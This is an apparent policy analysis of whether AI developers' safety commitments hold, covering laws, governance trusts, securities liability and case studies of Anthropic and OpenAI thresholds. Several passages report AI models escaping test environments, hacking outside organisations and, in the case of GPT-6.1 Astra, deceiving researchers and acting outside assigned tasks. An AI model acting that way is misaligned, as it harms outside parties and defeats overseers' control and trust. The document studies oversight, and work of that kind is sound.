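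Companies reasonably object to following several different laws, and a strong national law would be better than three weak state ones. But replacing the state laws early would lose information about how well they work. Ziosi describes a dilemma for governments, which may entrench ineffective policies if they act too soon and leave people unprotected if they wait. If SB 53 stays in force long enough, California's experience with it could help Congress write a better law.

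### How hard each kind of rule is to reverse

The table describes the usual American procedures.

| Kind of rule | Who can reverse it | How fast | How visibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president, or a court that finds it unconstitutional | Usually months or years | Public votes, though a long bill can hide a change |
| Agency rule | The agency, Congress or a court | Usually months or years | The agency normally publishes a draft, takes comments and gives reasons |
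| Executive order | The president or a successor; a court can block it | The same day | The president publishes the new order but need not justify it in detail |
| Voluntary accord | Any company that signed it | Immediately | A formal withdrawal is public, but neglect may not be |

A safety policy with a 60-day notice period would be slower to reverse than an executive order. Anthropic's present policy is also harder to change than an executive order in some ways, since the board has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But an executive order can direct federal agencies and affect every developer at once.

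The table covers only formal reversals. An administration can also weaken a statute without repealing it by leaving posts empty, bringing no cases or interpreting the wording narrowly, much as a developer can reinterpret its own policy. Deadlines, published enforcement statistics and a right for outsiders to complain make such weakening easier to detect.

A durable rule is also harder to correct if it is bad. Congress could deal with this by putting the duty itself in a statute and letting an agency update the technical details after public consultation. For instance, the duty to test for dangerous abilities could stay the same for decades while the agency replaced the tests every year.

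### Amodei's proposals for legislation

In November 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a possible federal law that would require developers to assess the risks of their models, undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement" (AI building better AI, which then does the same) and control the pace of frontier AI development. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers need to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely.

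Anthropic has voluntarily taken some first steps, such as beginning to work with embedded evaluators, and hopes to formalise them over time. Until it does, it can reverse them much as it can its other voluntary commitments.

The first three elements would mostly produce evidence, and legislators could enact them without settling how dangerous AI is. The speed limits are harder because, to enforce one, an agency would have to measure how fast a company's AI is improving and how much of that improvement is due to AI. Anthropic has rewritten its own threshold for automated research five times, which suggests how hard that is. A badly chosen limit could miss the danger or stop harmless work.

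A limit that holds every company to the same maximum rate of improvement could also keep the leaders, including Anthropic, ahead. Just Security makes a similar complaint about the June order, which it thinks lets the largest developers help write rules that keep smaller rivals out. This risk is a reason for an independent agency to set the limit, but it doesn't make the limit a bad idea.

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei proposes seeking coordination with China on safety while maintaining export controls. These aims conflict somewhat, since China may want looser controls in return for its cooperation. An American limit could still be useful before any such agreement because it would bind several of the world's leading developers at once, so none of them could cite the other American companies as a reason to drop a delay.

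Another proposal in Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would give oversight to a civilian-led body. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan argues that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". Congress also has a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require transparency, independent audits and security testing.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

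On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

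Developers most often justify escape clauses by arguing that a careless competitor abroad will continue anyway. An international agreement could address that argument. Incident disclosure may be the most promising part of such an agreement, because governments can share warnings even if they disagree about regulation.

The G20 works by consensus, however, so the United States and China would both have to accept the text. In 2026 all the members endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American-backed document that favours light regulation and discourages new regulatory agencies. A compact that requires independent checks would have to be compatible with those principles or replace them. To get every member to sign, negotiators might have to leave "control" undefined, and a government could then claim to comply whatever its companies did.

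A non-binding compact would also be easy to neglect. Six of the companies that promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks still had none ten months after the deadline. Governments might do no better unless the compact set each a deadline for passing a law and named someone to report which governments had missed theirs.

Britain could pass its own law without waiting for the G20. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, Business Quarter reported in December. A British law would cover fewer companies than a global agreement, but it could require incident reports and independent testing for models sold in Britain.

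## Tying the promise to the company's charter, investors and contracts

A developer can give its promises legal force without a new law. It can let people with no financial stake choose its directors, or sign contracts that make breaking a promise expensive. Existing laws on companies, charities, share sales and advertising also apply to it.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law requires the directors to balance this purpose against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company materially affects.

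Public benefit corporation status allows directors to put safety first but hardly obliges them to. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter, which was so high that the company's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered that. But Anthropic's purpose mentions no capability threshold, safeguard or pause. Its board could say it was serving humanity whether it held back a dangerous model or released it to stay ahead of a careless competitor.

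Few people can challenge the board's choice in court. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Under Delaware law, stockholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 in November 2026, so a fund with about 24,100 of them could now sue. Before the offering, it would have needed 2% of the company. The fund would probably lose, because Delaware law protects an informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest unless nobody of sound judgement would have approved it.

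### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust gets its power

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) because it didn't think the public benefit form was enough. The LTBT is a "purpose trust", so its trustees must serve a stated purpose, which is the same as Anthropic's. It has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five in 2023, and trustees now elect their successors to one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four current trustees, including Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and one vacancy.

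The Trust's main power comes from a special class of stock that entitles it to elect directors. The number it could elect rose in stages, based on dates and on how much money Anthropic had raised. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, although one of those seats requires additional approval.

The offering left the Trust's four seats alone but changed who controls the other three.

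| Share class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Four of the seven board seats |
| F | A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which fills the other three seats |
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them |
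| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that before the offering, common shareholders elected two directors and investors with preferred shares elected one. Now the founders can choose all three. The change protects Anthropic from investors who want it to launch a model too early, but not from founders who want the same thing. The founders' special share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in their holding company for 90 days.

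The Trust can restrain the founders only indirectly. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus gives the Trust no authority over daily management or strategy. The Trust can't veto a weaker RSP, but it can replace directors who approved one. Anthropic must also notify the Trust before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which gives the Trust's directors a chance to object. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), however, reports that the Trust can stop some company decisions outright.

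These powers matter less if the Trust is slow to use them. It planned to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce one until May 2024. In October 2026, one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant, so its three directors no longer had a majority. The chief executive could normally have broken a tie between them and the other three directors.

### Who can overrule the Trust

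Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and gave stockholders a "failsafe", a way to change its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports the required majorities from the charter in force in 2024. From November 2025, changing the Trust's powers would take 85% of the general voting power, or a combination of large majorities among the founders and different groups of investors. It would also take 75% of the board, which meant four directors on the five-member board planned at the time, including at least two of the Trust's three.

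The charter is only one of the relevant documents. Another is the trust agreement, which governs the trustees and which Anthropic had not published when loops wrote in October 2026. Loops could find nothing in the updated charter that let shareholders override the Trust, and inferred that the mechanism was in the trust agreement. The Trust's designers have said that the agreement lets the company and some long-standing stockholders enforce it. AI Lab Watch worries that they could use this right to undermine the Trust.

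The offering probably changed the failsafe again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust protects the public better from outside investors than from Anthropic's own leaders. But employees who joined for the company's safety mission might refuse to help the founders remove this check on their power.

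*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) defends this kind of failsafe, arguing that people who answer to nobody can harm both the investors and the mission. Its main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could override the company's owner, Unilever, to protect its social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would end sales in Israel through their licensee there. After a long fight, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently.

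Fried and Reiter say OpenAI had a similar failure in 2023. Its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he soon returned and all but one of the original directors left. Some of the most safety-minded researchers later left and started potential competitors.

Two failures are weak evidence against independent guardians in general, but the OpenAI case shows that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may not be enough if staff and investors side with the executive. Anthropic's failsafe lowers the risk of such a crisis, but Fried and Reiter acknowledge that it also makes the trustees more likely to do too little. A trustee who expects the founders and employees to reverse an unpopular decision has less reason to make it.

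### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise its use of charitable assets. This gave them leverage when OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. They agreed not to oppose the restructuring after OpenAI accepted conditions.

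Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced several that concern safety:

- On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
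- The committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings but can't be one of its directors.
- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The first condition is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation because it excludes profit from consideration altogether. The committee's power is also unusual. OpenAI's chief executive can amend the Preparedness Framework, but the committee can still stop a launch under the new version.

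The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments, and OpenAI can't release itself from them with a board vote. But the commitments mostly determine who makes safety decisions and what they may consider. They don't set a threshold or a safeguard, and it isn't clear that the notice requirement would apply if OpenAI loosened one. The foundation's independence is also limited, because nearly all its directors sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect and so were largely supervising themselves.

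An attorney general also has to find out that something is wrong. The committee meets in private, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had ignored the shareholders' interests or had given in to them and cited the mission as its reason.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it, sued as a private individual to enforce its founding promises, objecting to its shift away from its original nonprofit form. A jury rejected the $150 billion lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

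Musk lost despite his money and close knowledge of OpenAI's early years, so a small donor or a former employee has little chance. But the verdict doesn't settle whether an attorney general could enforce the nonprofit's mission. Musk had to rely on much older promises, while an attorney general represents the public and can rely on the 2025 commitments, which OpenAI made in writing to the officials who would enforce them.

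Fortune (2026) reports that the case also brought out testimony from former board members that Altman had misled them. A plaintiff can lose and still make a company's past conduct much more visible, but Musk did so through a huge lawsuit that would be impractical for most people.

### What a company tells investors

A company that offers shares to the American public must describe its business and main risks in a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of those shares sue if, on the day it took effect, the statement contained an important falsehood or was misleading because it left something out. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't use that defence.

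Anthropic (2026) announced that its offering covered 1.127 billion shares. If the price fell from $83 to $60 after investors discovered that a statement about safety was false, and every buyer still held their shares, the damages could reach $23 a share, or about $26 billion. Anthropic could reduce the damages by proving that something else had caused part of the fall. Even 1% of $26 billion would be about 260 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

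The rules seem to have affected what Anthropic disclosed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of its filing.

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2026 | It might fail to identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards |
| 2 November 2026 | It had failed to do so in the past, and "may imminently meet" its automated-research threshold |
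| 10 November 2026 | It had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models |

The first change fits a familiar rule in American courts, which have found companies' warnings misleading when they described a problem as only possible after it had already happened. The second change came eight days before the registration statement took effect, so the final version could have led to a lawsuit if it had still said that Anthropic "may" meet a threshold it had already met.

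Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public may have learned of it sooner because Anthropic was selling shares. Anthropic might have disclosed it soon anyway, but companies rarely have such a strong reason to correct a safety statement within days.

This liability covers false and misleading statements but not changes of policy. Suppose a company accurately states in its prospectus that it logs all its critical AI development work. If it announces a month later that it will stop, investors have no claim under Section 11, because the statement was true when they relied on it. Investors can also sue over misleading statements that a listed company makes later, such as in its quarterly reports, but they usually have to prove that the company misled them deliberately or recklessly.

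Securities law also compensates investors rather than the people whom the AI endangers. If a company secretly drops a safeguard and its share price falls when the truth comes out, investors can sue to recover their losses. But if investors think the company will earn more without the safeguard, the price might rise, leaving them with no loss to sue over.

As with SB 53, companies can protect themselves by promising less. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will not slow frontier AI development on its own, so investors could hardly claim that it had promised to. Google's 2004 prospectus included its motto, "Don't Be Evil", but the motto was not legally binding.

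### What a company tells customers

Consumer-protection law works in much the same way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and every state has a similar law that its attorney general can enforce. In many states, customers who lost money can sue too. A statement is generally deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their choice.

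Privacy policies are an encouraging precedent for making AI developers' safety policies enforceable. Many American companies published a privacy policy before any law required it, and the FTC then took action against those that broke their own policies. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated an earlier FTC order about its privacy practices. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an early test of whether safety policies can be enforced in the same way.

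A prosecutor would have to show that a safety promise mattered to customers. A bank that bought a model might care a great deal how well its developer guards the weights, but someone who uses the same model to write emails may not, even though stolen weights could endanger millions of people.

Customers usually can't object if the company changes its promise openly and only for the future. Promises that people have already acted on are a partial exception. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme, for applying a looser privacy policy to data it had collected under a stricter one. A business that paid for a year of AI services because of a specific safeguard might make a similar argument if the developer removed the safeguard after three months. This would be a new use of the rule, and it would protect the customer only until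 the year ended.

### Contracts that put a price on changing the policy

Laws against misleading statements mainly make a quiet reversal more expensive. A contract can also make an open revision expensive by requiring the developer to pay whenever it loosens its policy, even if it announces the change and explains it honestly.

| Arrangement | Who would enforce it | What the developer would lose | Has an AI developer adopted it? |
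|---|---|---|---|
| Customer contract | The customer | Refunds and future business | No known example, but most contracts are private |
| Loan or corporate bond | The lender or bondholders | Higher interest or access to credit | No known example tied to a safety policy |
| Insurance condition | The insurer | Its cover, or a lower premium | Developers buy insurance, but its conditions are rarely public |
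| Forfeitable bond | An independent trustee or arbitrator | The deposit | No known example |

**Customers.** If a contract only requires a developer to follow "its safety policy", the developer can change its duty by changing the policy. The customer should name a particular edition of the policy and ask for a right to cancel with a refund if the developer loosens it. Large customers, such as governments, are the most likely to get such a clause, but they may waive it because they also want the newest model. As with Schelling's bets, the same clause would be much harder to escape in 500 contracts than in one.

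Some companies already sell bonds whose interest rate rises if they miss an environmental target. The Italian energy company Enel missed an emissions target for 2023 and had to pay an extra quarter of a percentage point on some of its bonds. An AI developer could agree to a similar clause with its lenders for its safety policy. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a financing arrangement large enough for such a clause to matter. On $42 billion of debt, an extra quarter of a point would cost $105 million a year, and a full point would cost $420 million.

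Anthropic's current financing may discourage it from pausing. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, so a long pause that reduced revenue could also make it harder to borrow. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the year after September 2026. These obligations increase what the company would lose by holding back a model. A developer that wants to be able to pause could negotiate an exception for revenue targets missed because of a pause its safety policy required.

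**Insurers.** An insurer could refuse to pay for harm that occurred while the developer was breaking its safety policy. Insurers already do something similar with cybersecurity. In 2022 Travelers, an American insurer, sued to cancel a policy, alleging that the insured company had misrepresented its use of multi-factor authentication, an extra check when people log in. Unlike most of the developer's customers, insurers also have a reason to inspect the developer before anything goes wrong.

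An insurer cares only about the losses it might have to cover. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, a disaster that does $300 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $1 billion. The insurer will therefore give too little weight to the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent. A rich developer could also go without insurance unless a law or an important customer required it.

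**Forfeitable bonds.** The closest equivalent to Schelling's bet is a deposit that the developer loses if it breaks or loosens its promise. American coal-mining companies must post bonds before they start digging, and regulators can use the money to restore the land if the companies don't. An AI developer could deposit money with an independent trustee, and an arbitrator with access to the developer's records could decide whether to release the money.

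In the earlier model, keeping a promise cost the developer $500 million and revising it openly cost $300 million. A $250 million bond would raise the cost of an open revision to $550 million, enough to make the developer keep its promise rather than revise it openly. The bond would equal less than a day and a half of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But it wouldn't prevent a quiet reversal that outsiders were unlikely to notice. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected cost of a quiet reversal would rise only from $200 million to $250 million, half the cost of keeping the promise.

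A bond also raises legal and practical problems. American courts often refuse to enforce a payment that looks like a punishment instead of a reasonable estimate of someone's loss, so the developer would need to hand over the money in advance under carefully written terms. The recipient should not depend on the developer for other funding, because it might then agree to overlook a breach. The arbitrator should be able to approve a change without the developer losing any money when the evidence shows that the old rule was useless or harmful. Otherwise, the developer might keep a bad safeguard just to get its deposit back.

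## What developers did when thresholds were reached

No AI developer is known to have posted a bond on its safety policy, so when a model reaches a threshold, the developer still mostly decides for itself whether to keep its promise. Anthropic and OpenAI have faced that decision several times since May 2025. A useful comparison of these cases covers what the policy required, who decided, what the company did, and what it gave up by doing so.

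### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and, for the first time, activated the safeguards for ASL-3, the third AI Safety Level in its RSP. These safeguards tightened security for the model's weights and added classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The RSP then in force required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough from the threshold or else add the safeguards. Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people planned how to acquire biological weapons. Those who used Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, according to *AI and Biological Risk*. Anthropic had set its risk threshold at five times. Anthropic judged the risk acceptable but was "unable to rule out ASL-3", so it added the safeguards.

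Outsiders would struggle to check that judgement. The control group scored 25%, so a threshold of five times its score would be 125%, which no model could have reached unless the scale went above 100%. Anthropic also didn't make clear where the figure of five came from, or exactly how skilled the participants were.

The policy left the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic released the model anyway, so the main burden of the safeguards was the extra computing power they required. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had reported that a similar system added 23.7% to the computation needed to run a model.

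Eight days before the release, Anthropic had made the security standard easier to meet. The standard had required protection against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". From 14 May, it excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic published the change and called it a minor revision, but the timing suggests that it could not, or did not want to, meet the old standard by the launch.

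Even so, this is probably the best example of a threshold rule working. Anthropic had an ambiguous result, and it acted because its policy required action in cases of doubt, without pressure from an accident or lawsuit.

### Lapses that Anthropic reported itself

In its October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted four departures from the RSP, including the tests that finished three days late. In response to one, it changed its practice and began tracking basic techniques missing from its tests. In response to the other three, it changed the rules by allowing more time between tests, rewording an ambiguous passage and dropping a fixed safety margin. Each change may have been sensible, but it is usually easier for a company to change a rule than to change how it works, and nobody outside Anthropic had a say in the choice.

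Anthropic disclosed a far more serious lapse in August 2026. Over eleven months, it ran 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic introduced the filters for Opus 4 in May 2025, and its August report covered events up to 15 July 2026, so the lapse seems to have lasted for most of the filters' first fourteen months.

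Contractors are fewer and easier to trace than the general public, which probably limited the danger. Anthropic failed to notice that the filters were off for contractors, and there is no sign that anyone there decided to switch them off and keep quiet about it. In February 2026, still unaware that the filters were off, the company published a risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. No outside reviewer corrected the rating, because METR's reviews that spring covered automated research and sabotage.

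The lapse brought Anthropic bad publicity and a worse rating, though rud.is notes that none of its four risk ratings rose above "low". Anthropic disclosed the lapse partly because it had a duty to publish Risk Reports. Zvi had expected Anthropic to have made mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected the company to reveal them all. Still, a company can announce a safeguard and sincerely believe for almost a year that it is running when it is not.

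### OpenAI's response to Astra

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI first faced this threshold in August 2026, a few weeks after other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face.

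| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, immediately after the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and said its largest planned run was still on hold |
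| 28 August | Restarted a large reinforcement learning run, apparently the same one |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| Later in September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. The framework is less clear about when that requirement begins. The April 2025 version requires safeguards during development if a model "reaches" Critical, and OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had reached it until 25 days after its first announcement. On a literal reading, OpenAI acted before it had to. Acting early was cautious, but because the framework doesn't clearly require it, OpenAI could wait for firmer evidence next time and still claim to be following its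 policy.

In its three announcements about Astra, OpenAI never named the people who decided on the pause, so outsiders can't tell whether the Safety Advisory Group had asked for something stricter than OpenAI's leaders approved. They also can't tell whether the board committee that oversees such decisions was involved.

### Why OpenAI paused its training

OpenAI said on 18 August that it was slowing down because of both the Hugging Face intrusion and the early evidence about Astra. In its September account, it described the two-week halt as following the intrusion and said the purpose was to secure its training systems. The halt therefore does not prove that the Preparedness Framework can stop a training run.

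The intrusion would have given OpenAI strong reasons to stop even without a framework. Its agents had attacked another company, fifteen attorneys general were asking questions, and OpenAI needed to prevent a repeat. The halt also covered OpenAI's latest models in general, not just Astra. The framework more plausibly explains the narrower restrictions that OpenAI announced on 7 August, which applied to Astra and which OpenAI explicitly linked to the Critical threshold. A model that reached Critical when there was no such incident would be a better test of whether the framework affects what OpenAI does.

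OpenAI's conditions for restarting its largest run were loose. It wanted to do smaller training runs first, check its safeguards and collect more evidence that its models behaved as intended, but it published no pass mark for these steps. When it restarted the run ten days later, it announced neither the restart nor the results. It disclosed the restart on 1 September. OpenAI could have set a condition that outsiders could check, such as requiring that a named testing group spend two weeks trying to break out of the new training environment and fail.

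OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its response, and on 18 August a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. It estimated that the new monitoring needed about 20% as much computation as the work it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that, after the release, the safeguards might also mistakenly interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

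But OpenAI was selling the model within weeks. It gave up little by keeping its promise (B was small, in terms of the earlier model of a developer's choice), because it could quickly build safeguards that it considered adequate. The case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if the safeguards took a year.

OpenAI also judged for itself whether the safeguards were adequate. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, not counting requests that other filters would catch. OpenAI also set traps, based on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but the framework sets no minimum refusal rate for a Critical model,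 so no result could have clearly failed.

In *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026), Constantin thought OpenAI might be the first leading laboratory to slow down because of what its own AI could do. Constantin added that OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in the previous three weeks. In Muncaster's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (2026), the security specialist John Strand complained that AI companies had called for safeguards more than a year earlier without adopting them, and argued that they need outside oversight. Nick Mo, who runs a security company, objected that attackers could already get similar abilities from open-weight models, so restricting legitimate customers would only make defence harder.

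Anthropic did not pause that month as OpenAI had. It said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This was a bold claim, because Anthropic's models had recently got out of a test environment and hacked three outside organisations.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

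At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled a model it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and one about reporting what it had done.

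The Preparedness Framework probably didn't require the cancellation, at least not directly. Its thresholds concern what a model can do, and none depends on its honesty. But GPT-6.1 Astra would presumably have been Critical for cybersecurity, like the model it was meant to replace, and OpenAI had written that safeguards at that level must also cover a model that takes unauthorised actions. A model more inclined to exceed its instructions might have failed that requirement. However, Jain compared Astra with its predecessor and did not describe it as failing the framework's standard.

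OpenAI gave up an upgrade that it expected to be much better at working without human help. It could still sell GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so it gave up less than a company with nothing else to offer would have.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes hold back a product for safety reasons, but weak evidence about the policy, because the decision was at their discretion and they could make a worse one next time without breaking any promise. OpenAI could change that by adding a rule to its framework against releasing a model that does worse than its predecessor on a named set of honesty tests.

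### When Anthropic's AI research sped up

Anthropic's threshold for automated research was harder to judge than OpenAI's because it depended mainly on how fast the company was improving its models. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had accelerated its progress by less than a factor of two. It was less confident in the private version. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it admitted it was "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two.

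METR read both versions and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they hadn't.

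The threshold's wording made a practical difference. In 2025, Anthropic had to act on Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. In August 2026 it apparently couldn't rule out a crossing of the automated research threshold either, but under the newer wording a crossing counts only once Anthropic determines that it has happened. Anthropic made that determination on 10 November, 88 days after publishing the Risk Report. Under the 2025 burden of proof, the threshold would probably have applied in August.

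From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers, but it did not try the unreleased models itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The individual estimates vary widely.

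| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them | Relies partly on evidence the public can't see |
| METR's main analysis of an index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 | The range ignores uncertainty about which models to include |
| The same index with other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Most of these versions fit the data about equally well |

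METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was then making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

People could accept METR's figures and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thought in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it had. On Cotra's reading, progress has to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much, and AI has to be a plausible cause. Both conditions seemed to be met. But the policy also compares progress with what Anthropic would expect without AI's help. If AI contributes a factor of 1.7, a strict reader could say that Anthropic was slightly short of the threshold.

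Cotra supports the estimate with a rough calculation. For overall progress to double, researchers would have to improve algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast. Testing new algorithms takes computing power as well as labour. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour must grow by the square of the improvement, or about four to nine times. Cotra adds a bit more because the easiest discoveries run out sooner, to reach about ten. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated the boost to their own work at about twelve times. The two figures are surprisingly close, but METR considered the polls very loose evidence, and a different assumption about computing power would change the calculation a lot.

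### What Anthropic had to do next

On 10 November Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that it did not believe its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the disclosure is about where the company's research is heading.

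No outsider had the job of checking the finding. METR does test Anthropic's models before release, and METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. That judgment covers the part of the threshold about replacing the research staff, but not the part about the rate of progress. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular Anthropic threshold.

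The policy did not require Anthropic to stop anything at the threshold. Zinner lists what Anthropic planned to do instead:

- record critical AI development work and have AI search the records for threats from staff or from AI systems
- pursue ambitious security research
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their inner workings
- get better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its bug-bounty programmes combined

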